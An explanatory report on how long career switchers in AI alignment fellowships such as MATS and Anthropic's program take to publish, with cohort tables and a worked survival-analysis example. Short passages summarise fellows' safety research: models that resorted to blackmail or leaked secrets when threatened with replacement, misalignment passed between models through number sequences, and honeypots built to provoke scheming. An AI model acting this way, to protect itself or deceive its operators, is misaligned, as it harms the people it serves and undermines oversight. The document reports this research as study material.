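# How long career switchers take to produce alignment research: the evidence from fellowship programs

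## The fellowships and how ramp-up time is counted

AI alignment research is about making AI systems act as intended and detecting when they do not. Many people enter it from other fields, such as physics, mathematics and software engineering. A common route is the research fellowship, a funded term, usually of two to six months, in which a newcomer (the fellow) works on a project under an experienced researcher (the mentor). Unlike students in a university course, fellows start research almost immediately, and they leave on a fixed date, which employees do not.

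How long these career switchers take to produce publishable work depends, more than one might expect, on the choice of start and end dates. Publishable work here means a result written up to the standard of a research paper, whether or not a venue has accepted it. The answer matters to people considering the move and to the funders who would pay for it.

### What alignment researchers do

MATS, a fellowship program in Berkeley and London, divides its work into broad research areas called tracks. It describes the empirical track as its largest and as the most common entry point into technical AI safety research. Fellows in this track run experiments in which they train language models, alter them or measure their behavior, and they use the results to decide what to try next.

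A project from the fellowship run by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, illustrates the work. According to Anthropic's summary, fellows had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers, then trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student acquired the preference too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misalignment spread the same way, even after rigorous filtering of the data, but only when teacher and student shared the same base model. Work like this requires strong Python skills, some practice at running models, and "research taste", the field's term for judgment about which problems to choose, which experiments to run and when to stop. Software engineers usually have the Python skills when they arrive.

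The other empirical topics Anthropic lists include scalable oversight (keeping very capable models helpful and honest even once they surpass people), adversarial robustness and AI control (keeping systems safe in unfamiliar or hostile conditions), and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study the failure).

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. One group of Anthropic fellows built and released a tool for drawing attribution graphs, which are partial maps of the internal steps that lead a model to a particular output. Researchers can use it to change the value of one internal feature and see whether the output changes, which tests a guess about what the feature does. Interpretability work is also mostly experimental, though some of it is close to mathematics.

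Theory projects differ from empirical ones in relying on definitions and proofs. A typical question, from a theory project at MATS, is when one learning process with limited reasoning power should come to trust another. Mathematicians and physicists can use more of what they already know in this work. One project leader at MATS asks for mathematics, physics or computer science at the level of a strong undergraduate, and another wants the tools of statistical physics or nonlinear dynamics. But MATS says that theory outputs typically take longer than empirical ones, and it expects many fellows to keep refining theirs after the program ends. So if a mathematician in a theory project publishes later than an engineer in an empirical one, the reason may be the kind of work rather than the person.

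### MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program

MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) has run since late 2021 and had taken in 631 people by September 2026, according to its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Not all of them did technical alignment research. The program's seven current tracks include policy and governance, biosecurity, and founding new organizations.

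The MATS cohort starting in January 2027 will run for 12 weeks at 40 hours a week. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists a stipend of $1,600 a week, plus travel, housing and weekday meals. MATS also offers fellows on technical tracks up to $16,000 a month to rent computing power for experiments on models. Applicants need no prior AI safety experience, and MATS says it welcomes technical researchers who have never done machine learning if they can show strong reasoning and research potential. Past fellows on the empirical track have ranged from undergraduates to senior industry researchers.

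Within a track, fellows join a stream, which is a mentor or group of mentors with a shared research agenda. The mentor meets them for at least an hour a week and answers messages in between. That adds up to a minimum of about 12 hours of meetings over the main phase, though many streams offer more. A research manager on the MATS staff also meets most fellows weekly to help them plan and clear obstacles.

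Fellows don't spend all 12 weeks on their projects. In the stream led by Anthropic's researchers, mentors pitch ideas at the start, fellows spend about a week trying some of them out, and projects begin in the second week. The traditional deliverables are a research plan midway through and a symposium presentation at the end. The empirical track's hoped-for outputs "by program end" include a finished paper, evaluation suites, software tools and technical reports.

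Fellows finish many papers after the main phase. Those with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can get a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which MATS says typically begins about two weeks after the main phase. Roughly 80% of those who apply for the extension get it. MATS says that fellows in the Anthropic stream frequently receive further funding and mentorship to complete their project, usually leading to a paper. A "MATS paper" can therefore represent three months of work or about fifteen. The length of the main phase also varies. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a 10-week cohort, from 28 September to 4 December.

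The Anthropic Fellows Program is newer and has changed faster. In the first announcement, Anthropic planned for 10 to 15 fellows to work full time for six months from March 2025. It mainly sought mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into AI safety, and it aimed for every fellow to produce a first-author or co-first-author paper by the end. The term is now four months, more than 200 fellows have taken part, and the stated aim has loosened to "public outputs, like a paper". Comparisons between early and late cohorts need to account for the shorter term and the looser aim.

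Applicants to Anthropic's fellowship need no PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers, and the company says it has had successful fellows from physics and mathematics. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it required fluent Python and full-time availability, and screened applicants with technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. The eligibility rules do not establish how much experience the successful applicants had. Fellows in those cohorts received $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for compute, but were not employees.

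Anthropic's researchers also mentor a stream at MATS, so the two programs' records are not fully independent evidence about how quickly newcomers can produce research. The programs share some mentoring habits and possibly some mentors.

### Similar programs

Several other organizations run variations on the format:

- LASR Labs, in London, puts participants in teams of three or four for 13 weeks, the first for weighing up possible projects and the other 12 for writing and submitting a paper. Past participants include engineers with a decade at Google and physics PhDs who had never worked directly on AI safety.
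- SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is remote and part-time, and offered more than 130 three-month projects in SPAR's spring 2026 round.
- Astra runs full time from September 2026 to February 2027, and Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* asks for strong Python and a basic knowledge of both machine learning and AI safety.
- The PIBBSS fellowship, about three months long, looks for researchers at PhD or postdoctoral level in fields such as mathematics, physics, neuroscience and philosophy.
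- Pivotal runs nine weeks in London, with up to six months of extension for strong projects.
- The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, a pilot that OpenAI (2026) scheduled from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, expects a substantial output such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

Papers finished "in three months" may represent very different amounts of work, depending on the fellowship. SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* lets participants choose anywhere from 5 to 20 hours a week, or 65 to 260 hours over a round. Twelve weeks at MATS come to 480 hours, and four months at Anthropic to nearly 700.

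### Kinds of publication

The quickest output is a post on a forum such as LessWrong, where much informal discussion of alignment takes place. The author decides when it is ready, and nobody reviews it beforehand. A preprint is a full research paper that its authors put online before peer review or without it. They also choose when to post it, so its date is the closest thing to a record of when the work was done.

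Workshops are small meetings on a single theme, attached to a large conference. They review papers quickly and often welcome unfinished work. ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, suggests a paper deadline of 1 February for its 2027 workshops and requires organizers to send authors decisions by 26 February.

The main conferences are slower and more selective, and in machine learning they carry the prestige that journals have in most sciences. Several reviewers criticize each full paper, the authors reply, and a more senior reviewer (the area chair) weighs the exchange. At NeurIPS, another leading conference, full papers for 2026 were due on 6 May. According to the NeurIPS timetable, authors saw their reviews on 22 July and decisions were due on 24 September, 141 days after the submission deadline. That wait is longer than any of the MATS main phases described above. ICLR's deadline for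 full papers was 25 September, one day after the NeurIPS decisions, with abstracts due a week earlier. Resubmitting a rejected paper to a second conference makes its acceptance date much later, even if the research was complete in May.

Author order also helps show who did the work. On most machine-learning papers, the first author did the largest part of the work, and the mentor's name tends to come last. Co-first authors share the first position, usually with a footnote marking equal contribution. Fellowships produce many such papers because fellows often work in pairs, as in interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's MATS stream. Co-first authorship is decent evidence that a fellow did a large share of the work, but weak evidence of whose idea the project was.

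### When the clock starts and stops

Ramp-up time is the time from a starting point to a first output, and a figure for it means little unless both are specified. The starting point could be at least four things: the decision to switch fields, the first day of full-time study, the offer of a place, or the first day of the program. Programs know the last two dates exactly but mostly have to ask participants for the first two, and the decision to switch fields may not have a date.

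The starting point for counting ramp-up time matters because applicants wait months for the program to begin. For the January 2027 cohort, MATS closed applications on 6 September 2026 and planned to send offers in the first half of November, for a start on 19 January. The gap between the deadline and the first day is 135 days, longer than the 81-day program. Applicants may well keep studying during that time, and a count that begins in January leaves that study out.

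Some programs include preparatory study, which makes the start date even less clear. Iliad's *Announcing* describes a month-long taught introduction to alignment and a separate three-month research fellowship, so someone who takes both has two possible start dates. *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* says that Nanda's stream begins with three part-time weeks of preparation for a research sprint, after which about eight candidates go on to a 12-week research phase. Counting from the start of the research phase leaves out the preparation and everyone who prepared but did not go on.

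A hypothetical example shows how much the figures can differ. Lena, a physicist, decides in late March 2026 to move into alignment research, and in mid-July she leaves her job to study full time. She applies to MATS, receives an offer in mid-November and starts on 19 January 2027. She and another fellow write a paper on a question her mentor proposed, and they post the preprint in mid-April. They submit it to NeurIPS in May and learn in late September that it has been accepted (assuming the conference keeps its 2026 calendar in 2027). Lena stays on for an extension, and in late March 2028 she posts a second preprint, on a question she came up with herself.

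Her ramp-up time, in months, is any of the following:

| Clock starts at | First preprint | Conference acceptance | First result from her own idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to switch | 13 | **18** | 24 |
| Full-time study | **9** | 14 | 20 |
| Offer of a place | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| First day of program | **3** | 8 | 14 |

Lena's move took 3, 9 or 18 months, depending on how the time is counted. A program would naturally report 3 months, while Lena would more likely say 18 if asked how long the move took. If she had also published early findings in a forum post six weeks into the program, someone could count it as a month and a half.

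The best way to measure ramp-up time depends on the question. A mentor deciding whether a 12-week project is feasible needs the time from first day to preprint. Someone budgeting their savings should count from the day their salary stops, and would plan around Lena's nine months. Conference acceptance is a useful check on quality because people outside the program have read the paper, but the time to acceptance depends on the review calendar as well as the researcher's pace.

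The last column is the hardest to fill in for real people, because publication records rarely show who came up with which idea. Who chooses the project also varies by program and mentor. Anthropic's mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose among them and help shape them. One MATS stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assigns the direction but lets fellows decide how to pursue it, while other mentors let fellows propose their own projects. LASR Labs sets aside a week for learning to identify promising projects, a skill it says "often takes many years" to learn. A fellow who picks a good project at a pitch session can be co-first author of a preprint three months later without having had to find a research question alone.

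## What programs report fellows finish in three to twelve months

Some fellows post a preprint within three months, but MATS asks only for a research plan and a symposium presentation from its main phase. *Applying to MATS* describes the presentation as a poster. Most papers come later, and the programs' publication figures depend heavily on which fellows they count and how long they wait before counting.

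### Ten to twelve weeks at MATS

All 87 MATS fellows in winter 2026 contributed to the poster session on 28 March. The session had 54 posters, so many fellows must have shared one. MATS sorted the posters by subject: 17 on interpretability, 13 on oversight and control, 8 on governance and strategy, and 16 on evaluations, security and the theory of agency.

Some posters reported substantial results. One team built an AI agent that entered more than 30 hacking competitions and reached the top 40 in the world rankings. Another automatically generated thousands of honeypots (situations that tempt a model to misbehave) to find out what triggers scheming. Other posters proposed a framework or made a theoretical argument. But MATS wrote these descriptions to showcase the projects, and nobody outside the program has to approve a poster.

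The summer 2025 cohort ended in much the same way. Its 98 fellows had ten weeks for their projects. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, ten projects then got spotlight talks, and every project was in the poster session.

A fast fellow could also have submitted a workshop paper that summer. *Apply to MATS 8.0* lists the program dates as 16 June to 22 August. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), held at NeurIPS, accepted submissions until 22 August, the day of the MATS symposium. Short papers could be up to four pages and long papers up to nine. A fellow who started on 16 June therefore had 67 days to produce a short paper. That seems feasible if the project went well from the start, but unlikely if it had to change direction.

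### The 2024 extension

MATS's *Winter 2024* reports that 63 fellows took part in that winter's main phase. Fifty applied for an extension from 1 April to 25 July 2024, and MATS accepted 36. Fellows needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and outside funding, so the 36 were probably the ones whose projects were going best.

Even they told MATS that by the end of the ten-week main phase they had only begun to build momentum and were "far from having strong results for publication". Many said the extension was often the only part of the program where they produced work they could show others. Sara Price, whom Anthropic now lists as a potential mentor for its own fellowship, called it the most valuable part of MATS because it left more time to explore independently and collaborate with people in other streams.

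The extension had fewer events and less contact with mentors, which gave fellows time to finish experiments and write. Two useful deadlines also fell within it, 22 May for NeurIPS and 29 May for an interpretability workshop at ICML, another leading conference. Nobody dropped out, but fellows were evenly split on whether their output had fallen short of, met or exceeded their original goals.

One group of new fellows was extending an earlier fellow's research but was not in touch with that person at first. MATS thinks an early introduction would have saved the group several weeks.

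MATS reported that about 75% of the extension fellows had published in some form, such as a conference paper, preprint, blog post or codebase. It said in one place that 57% of the fellows who had published anything had a peer-reviewed paper, and in another that 57% of all the extension fellows did.

| | If 57% of those who published | If 57% of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows with a peer-reviewed paper | about 15 | 20 or 21 |
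| Share of the 36 extension fellows | 43% | 57% |
| Share of the 63 main-phase fellows | 24% | 33% |

The bottom row is a minimum because it leaves out anyone who published without joining the extension. The lower reading is slightly more likely, because no whole number of people out of 16, 18 or 36 rounds to 57%. 8 out of 14 does, and 14 could be the number of people in a sample of 18 who had published something.

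Eighteen of the 36 fellows answered MATS's follow-up survey and interviews, about five months after the extension. Sixteen had answered an earlier survey near the end of the extension. MATS's career figures clearly come from the 18; the 17% who had not found work, for instance, are three people. If the publication figures come from the same 18, about 14 of them had published. The share for all 36 could then be anywhere from 39% to 89%, depending on how many of the other 18 had published. Fellows with a paper to report may also be more likely to answer a survey. MATS acknowledges this possible bias but says the answers fit what its staff had seen.

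MATS was still collecting answers in early December 2024, more than ten months after these fellows began the main phase. So the 75% covers most of a year, although the extension lasted only four months.

### Neel Nanda's interpretability stream

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, runs a MATS stream with the clearest timetable of any. Each applicant first chooses an interpretability problem, works on it for about 12 hours (20 at most) and sends in a write-up, with up to two more hours for a summary. Applicants can study beforehand for as long as they like, and that time doesn't count toward the limit.

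About 32 people then enter a five-week online trial. They prepare part time for three weeks, then work in pairs on a full-time, two-week research sprint. Nanda chooses the final eight or so largely based on the sprint. During the 12-week research phase, each pair writes a paper and meets with him for an hour and a half a week. Afterwards, they can take an extension of 3 to 12 months to finish the paper and sometimes write a second.

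The dates of the 2025–26 round are below, followed by the deadline, decision date and opening day of NeurIPS 2026.

| Step | Date | Months since application deadline | Months since research phase began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications due | 29 August 2025 | 0 | |
| Trial begins | 29 September 2025 | 1.0 | |
| Research phase begins | 5 January 2026 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Research phase ends | 27 March 2026 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
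| NeurIPS papers due | 6 May 2026 | **8.2** | **4.0** |
| NeurIPS decisions | 24 September 2026 | **12.8** | **8.6** |
| NeurIPS opens | 9 December 2026 | 15.3 | 11.1 |

A pair that met the May deadline would have submitted four months after starting the research phase, but more than eight months after applying. Acceptance would come almost 13 months after the application. May is also a reasonable guess for the preprint's date.

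The next round fits the conference calendar about as well. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Vivian Ha, 2025) lists an application deadline of 23 December 2025 and a research phase from 1 June to 21 August 2026. ICLR's deadline of 25 September came just under four months after the research phase began and nine months after the application deadline. In both rounds, fellows had five or six weeks between the end of the research phase and the conference deadline to finish a paper that needed a little longer.

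Fellows can get a result faster by submitting to a workshop. The application deadline in Nanda's *MATS Applications* for the summer 2025 round was 28 February. Someone who applied that day and submitted to the interpretability workshop on 22 August would have taken just under six months.

Nanda reports that by August 2025 he had mentored 50 junior researchers over three years, and had supervised more than 30 MATS papers and 15 papers at top conferences. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, he has now worked with about 60 fellows.

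His summary of how individual fellows do is less consistent. In one announcement he wrote that the typical fellow publishes at least one co-first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference, that *all* recent fellows had done so, and, in a footnote, that *almost all* had. He also noted there that many of the 30 papers were too recent to have finished peer review. "Almost all" is therefore the safer claim, though it probably still includes some papers that reviewers had yet to judge.

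Fellows do not seem to need prior experience in interpretability. Five of the eight fellows in summer 2025 had very little. About five weeks into the research phase, halfway through it, some of them had already helped explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on something narrow, such as writing buggy code, makes it behave badly in general. They had applied nearly five months earlier and gone through the trial in between.

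In summer 2025, eight to ten people who did not advance past the trial still wrote papers based on their sprint projects, with Nanda's help. If that trial had about 32 participants, like the next one, and all eight who advanced also published, around half of the people who entered the trial produced a paper. For someone who has just won a trial place, that figure is more useful than the near-perfect publication record of the final eight.

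### Anthropic's first cohort

Anthropic's most quoted figure is that over 80% of fellows produced papers. When Anthropic advertised the May and July 2026 cohorts, it applied the figure to "our previous cohorts". Later wording, on a University of Chicago page for graduate students, applies it only to "one of our earlier cohorts". *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, an article on the technology careers site Built In, identifies that cohort as the first.

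Anthropic planned to have 10 to 15 fellows in that cohort. If it kept to that plan, "over 80%" means between 9 and 13 people, and one more fellow without a paper would have lowered the figure by 7 to 10 percentage points. The fellows may also have had longer than the planned six months to finish a paper. They were due to start in mid-March 2025, and Anthropic was using the figure in an advertisement with a deadline of 12 January 2026, ten months later.

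More recently, Anthropic reported that across the whole program, over 65% of its more than 200 fellows have published work from their fellowship, which is at least 130 people. This share will probably rise, since the data are censored, meaning that some fellows count as unpublished only because they have not had time to publish. Anthropic gave the figure while taking applications due by 18 October 2026, when fellows who had started in July could not yet have completed their four months.

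The two figures also measure different things. A fellow can produce a paper without publishing it, and the published work Anthropic cites includes software.

The dates of several early outputs give a better idea of speed. The quickest was the tool for drawing attribution graphs. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), the fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed the software library, mentored by two Anthropic researchers. Decode Research, which one of the 2024 MATS extension fellows had co-founded, connected it to a public website. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) presented the library at a workshop in November in their paper *circuit-tracer*.

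Fellows also worked on training without human labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had models label a set of questions, favoring labels that were consistent with one another, and then trained the models on those labels. This matched training on correct labels and beat training on labels from crowdworkers. Another group built tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, 2025).

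The best-known project, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies. When a model learned that the company planned to replace it, or that its goals conflicted with the company's new direction, models from every developer at least sometimes turned to harmful behavior such as blackmail or leaking secrets. In one test with both a threat and a conflict, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96 of 100 runs. Explicit instructions against such behavior lowered the rate to 37%. On 26 June, Wolf (2025) reported in *When AI Agents Turn Rogue* that the study had come out that week.

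| Output | Date | Months after mid-March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit-tracing tool | 29 May 2025 | 2.5 |
| Paper on training without human labels | June 2025 | about 3 |
| Agentic misalignment study | late June 2025 | just over 3 |
| Paper on longer reasoning | July 2025 | about 4 |
| Workshop paper on the circuit-tracing tool | 9 November 2025 | 8 |

The paper on subliminal learning was also public by early August, less than five months after the planned start. Counting from the 20 January application deadline would add about two months to each figure.

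These are fast results for a new program, but the fellows had a lot to build on. The circuit-tracing tool implements a method that Anthropic's interpretability researchers had just introduced, and for one family of models it used components from an earlier project. The paper on training without human labels has 15 authors, who also tried their method on an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which few newcomers could do outside Anthropic. The work on longer reasoning was inspired by earlier research on tasks where larger models do worse. The agentic misalignment study expanded on a blackmail scenario that Anthropic had already reported in its safety documentation for Claude 4.

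Some of the contributors also had earlier research experience. The workshop paper lists Hanna's affiliation as a research institute at the University of Amsterdam. MATS lists the agentic misalignment study as the work of an alumnus, so at least one contributor had already completed another fellowship. If that person was one of Anthropic's fellows, their three months at Anthropic were only the last part of a ramp-up that began at MATS. Both programs can fairly claim the study, but adding their totals together would count it twice.

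### Three, six and twelve months

After three months, a typical fellow has a poster and some partial results. Some fellows have a preprint by then, but the clearest examples come from Anthropic's small first cohort, whose projects had unusually good starting material. Someone who starts with only a broad topic will probably need longer.

A fellow who continues full time has a good chance of submitting a paper within six months. The timetable of Nanda's stream allows a conference submission after four months, and fellows in the 2024 MATS extension reached their NeurIPS deadline at about the same stage. But when MATS counted several months later, a quarter of the extension fellows had apparently published nothing, not even a blog post or code. Submitting within six months is therefore a reasonable target, but it isn't safe to assume when budgeting.

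Twelve months is long enough for a first peer-review decision. Nanda says nearly all of his recent fellows eventually get a conference paper. In the broader group in the 2024 extension, about half had a peer-reviewed paper after most of a year, with a wide margin of error. The share is presumably lower for fellows who leave after the main phase, since many of them lose the time and funding to finish.

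### Why program reports look favorable

Most of these figures come from pages that invite people to apply, so programs have a reason to quote their best cohort. Anthropic, for example, could truthfully quote 80% or 65%, but an applicant who saw only the 80% figure would probably expect too much.

Programs also tend to report results only for the people who got furthest. The 75% figure for the MATS extension excludes 27 of the 63 fellows in the main phase, and Nanda's record excludes most of the people who entered his trial. Both also exclude applicants who never got in.

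MATS's overall totals cover more people and look less impressive per person. *Apply to MATS 9.0* reports that MATS had supported more than 450 people and that researchers from the program had co-authored more than 115 preprints in three and a half years, or roughly one preprint for every four people. By autumn 2026, MATS was reporting more than 215 research publications over four years, or about one for every three of the 631 people it had taken in. The second count may include kinds of publication that the first did not, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks.

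Papers per person doesn't measure the share of people who publish. If each of the 115 preprints had two MATS authors and nobody appeared on more than one, about half of the 450 people would have published. If a few people wrote most of the preprints, the share would be much lower. The totals also include fellows in governance and other fields, who may not have intended to write a machine-learning paper. Citations are even less informative about the typical fellow. MATS's total rose from 5,200 to 17,000 between the two counts, but a handful of popular papers could account for most of the increase.

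Finally, programs decide what counts as an output. In May 2025 some of Anthropic's fellows were looking for internal features that make a model act like a "misaligned persona". They stopped when they learned that OpenAI had done similar work, and shared their initial results in a forum post, *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models*. The post is useful to other researchers, and dropping the project was probably sensible. A program that counts any public output would record the post as a success, but one that counts only papers would record nothing, and the fellows would have to start another project with less of their term left.

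## Publication counts followed across cohorts

Program reports mostly describe the fellows who got furthest. A 2026 analysis of MATS's tracker of alumni publications covers five successive programs, including fellows who left after the main phase and those who published nothing. The analysis gives the broadest count of how many MATS fellows end up with a paper, but it has no publication dates, so it cannot directly show how long fellows took to publish.

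### The cohort table

MATS numbers the phases of each program, so the main phase of the ninth is 9.0 and its extension is 9.1. The counts below come from MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, which lists each fellow once, under their latest phase. Someone who stayed for the extension in 2024 appears under 5.1, not 5.0. The ".0" rows for the older programs therefore contain only people who did not extend.

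The table shows how many fellows had at least one tracked publication. The months run from the first day of the main phase to 10 May 2026, the stated date of the analysis.

| Program | Began | Months | Main phase only (.0) | Extension (.1) | All fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | January 2024 | 28 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 65% |
| 6 | June 2024 | 23 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 76% |
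| 7 | January 2025 | 16 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 77% |
| 8 | June 2025 | 11 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 59% |
| 9 | January 2026 | 4 | 12 of 87 (14%) | no row yet | **14%** |

Across programs 5 to 8, 203 of 295 fellows (69%) had published. The share was 75% among those who extended and 59% among those who did not.

Some people are missing from the older rows. The fifth program had 63 fellows, of whom 36 extended, but the table has only 51, of whom 25 extended. Eleven of the 12 missing fellows were therefore extension fellows. Some of the 12 may have come back for a later program, which would move them to a later row, and others may never have been in the tracker. The share for the fifth program would be 52% if none of them had published and 71% if all of them had. The table also has only 75 fellows from the sixth program, which MATS says had about 90.

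Mentors in the fifth program told MATS that 77% of the fellows they evaluated could achieve a top conference paper within a year. This was a judgment of potential rather than a forecast, but more than two years later, even by the higher figure, a smaller share had a tracked publication of any kind.

### Who made the analysis

The table is one of 31 analyses published on a separate website from MATS's own. The overview of the set, MATS (2026), is dated 10 May 2026 and names no author. Whoever made the set had application data, mentor evaluations and internal reviews, so it is probably a working document by MATS staff or someone working for them. It also looks machine-assisted, because the technical notes describe automated tests and a form error "saved to project memory", which is how an AI coding assistant might record something for later. MATS does not appear to have publicly acknowledged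 or corrected the analysis.

The tables are more reliable than the conclusions below them. For example, MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes a growing share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's, but its table shows that share falling from 44% to 35%. The tables also contain small errors. One lists 12 published fellows for cohort 9.0, and another on the same page lists 13.

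Still, the counts closely match MATS's other published figures. The counts of 87 fellows in MATS 9.0 and 75 who continued into the 2025 extension match exactly, and the count of 96 for the eighth program is two short of the official 98. The records therefore seem genuine, and errors of one or two people would not change the overall results.

### Why the newest cohort is at 14%

Fellows in the ninth program had the least time to publish, about four months rather than the roughly six stated in the text. MATS scheduled the program's main phase from 5 January to 27 March 2026, so its first day was only 125 days before 10 May.

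The date of the analysis could also be wrong. The overview describes the summer 2026 program as having just started, although MATS's *Summer 2026* gives a June start date. If someone finished the text in early July, both remarks would be about right. Either way, fellows had four to six months, and many were probably still writing. The NeurIPS deadline fell four days before the stated date, so some may have submitted a paper but not yet posted it as a preprint.

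These data are censored, so for the 75 unpublished fellows in the ninth program, the tracker shows only that a first paper takes longer than four months. It records a fellow who posted a preprint on 20 May the same way as one who will never write one. An unpublished fellow from the fifth program has gone 28 months without a paper, which is much stronger evidence that they will not publish one.

The 14% also covers a different mix of people from the other ".0" figures. The table has no row for the ninth program's extension, which would have been only about a month old on 10 May, so the fellows who extended are presumably still under 9.0. The fair comparison is therefore with the last column of the table, where the eighth program is at 59% after 11 months.

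The table does not show how many people in the eighth program had published by 19 October 2025, when they were also 125 days in, so it cannot tell us whether fellows had become slower. The nearest substitute is a survey from the third quarter of 2025, in which 12 of 33 respondents from the eighth program (36%) told MATS that they had a publication. This was within three and a half months of starting, and 14% looks low by comparison.

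But the survey was voluntary, and successful alumni seem to have been more likely to respond. All ten respondents from the fifth program reported a publication, while the tracker lists one for only 65% of that program's fellows. The survey may also have counted work that the tracker leaves out. So the 36% is probably too high to serve as a benchmark.

MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* attributes the apparent decline mostly to later cohorts having had less time to publish. That is very likely right, although the publication counts alone cannot prove it. Mentors' ratings did not decline, averaging between 7.2 and 7.3 out of 10 for the sixth through eighth programs and 7.5 for the ninth.

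Time does not explain every difference in the table. Fellows in the fifth program had the most time to publish, yet their share is lower than those of the sixth and seventh. The missing extension fellows may account for part of this, and the programs may also have differed in their fellows and projects. The last column, read from bottom to top, therefore does not show how a single group progressed over time.

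### Estimating a typical time to a first paper

An invented data set shows how to handle censoring. Five fellows started 16 months ago. Four posted a first preprint, after 3, 5, 8 and 11 months, and the fifth has posted nothing. Another five started 4 months ago, and one posted a preprint after 3 months.

Four months in, the older cohort had one published fellow out of five, the same 20% that the newer cohort has at that stage. The older cohort has since reached 80% published, so the current gap between them is not evidence of a decline.

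The five fellows who have published took 3, 3, 5, 8 and 11 months to produce a first paper, a median of 5. That median is too low as an estimate for all fellows because it leaves out those who are taking longest. Counting the unpublished fellows as failures would also be wrong, since four of them have only just started.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, includes each unpublished fellow for as long as there is a record of them. For each month in which someone publishes, it takes the fellows who were still unpublished and under observation just before, and calculates the fraction who remained unpublished. Multiplying these fractions together gives the estimated share of all fellows still without a paper.

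| Month | Unpublished and under observation | First papers | Fraction remaining unpublished | Estimated share without a paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 80% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 60% |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | **40%** |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 20% |

In symbols, the share still without a paper at time *t* is

S(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*),

where the product runs over every publication time up to *t*, *dᵢ* is the number of people who publish at that time, and *nᵢ* is the number still unpublished and under observation just before it.

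Ten people are under observation at month 3 but only four at month 5, because two have published and the records of the four unpublished newcomers stop at month 4. The calculation includes the newcomers at month 3 and leaves them out after their records end. The estimated share of people who haven't yet published falls below 50% at month 8, so the median time to a first paper is 8 months rather than 5.

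The method assumes that the newcomers will publish at the same pace as earlier fellows did from that stage. If the program has become better or worse, this assumption fails, and it is safer to draw a separate curve for each cohort and compare the curves after the same number of months. The later steps of the curve also depend on very few people. If more than half of a group never publishes, the curve never reaches 50% and the group has no median.

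To do the same calculation for MATS, someone would need three dates for each fellow:

- the first day of their first MATS program (counting from the latest one would start a returning fellow's clock too late)
- the day their first paper from MATS became public, if it has
- the day someone last checked whether they had published.

Comparing the extension with the main phase would also require the dates each fellow entered and left the extension. MATS must have most of the program dates, and preprint servers show when papers first appeared. The paper dates on MATS's own website are unreliable. Its page for summer 2024 lists at least eleven papers under the same date, 10 March 2026, which is more likely when someone added them to the site than when they came out.

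The table allows a rough estimate even without those dates. In the eighth program, 59% of fellows had published within 11 months of starting, so the median time to a first publication was under 11 months. Counting the two missing fellows as unpublished only lowers the share to 58%. In the ninth program, 14% had published after about four months, so the median there is longer than that. If the two programs are alike, a typical MATS fellow first publishes between 4 and 11 months after starting. This range is wide, but unlike most of the figures that programs advertise, it includes the fellows who never extended.

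### Why extension fellows publish more

In each of the fifth through eighth programs, fellows who extended were more likely to have published than those who did not. The gaps were 22, 32, 10 and 15 percentage points, respectively. Only the sixth program's gap is hard to attribute to chance on its own, but the four together form a fairly convincing pattern.

One likely reason is that extension fellows get more paid months of research. Both groups have had the same amount of time since their program began, but extension fellows spend several more months working on their project full time, while those who leave may have to fit the writing around a job or a degree.

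Selection probably explains some of the gap as well. The entry requirements for the 2024 extension, for example, favored fellows whose projects were going well. Some fellows also choose to leave. Fellows who came to work on policy, or who have accepted a job, may not plan to write a paper, and the ".0" rows include them.

The strength of this selection depends on the share of fellows who extend. In the table, 44% of the sixth program's fellows extended, and 94% of those had published. In the eighth, 78% extended, and 63% of those had published. The eighth program's fellows have had a year less to publish, so the two publication rates are not directly comparable. But extending more fellows could lower the publication rate among both those who extend and those who leave, even if every individual did as well as before. The additional fellows are likely to be weaker than those who would have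 extended anyway and stronger than those who still leave.

MATS found in 2024 that extension fellows are usually finishing something they began in the main phase. A paper that appears three months into an extension therefore also depends on ten or twelve weeks of earlier work. A newcomer given the same three months without the main phase would probably not produce the same paper.

A fellow who leaves may still become a published author if their co-author extends and completes their joint paper. The table would then understate how much the additional months contributed.

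The table cannot show how much of the gap comes from each of these causes. Publication dates would help with the third, because a preprint from the first weeks of an extension must be mostly main-phase work. Selection is harder to measure because it would require comparing extension fellows with those who applied to extend and were narrowly rejected, and MATS turned down only 14 extension applicants in 2024.

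### Papers per participant

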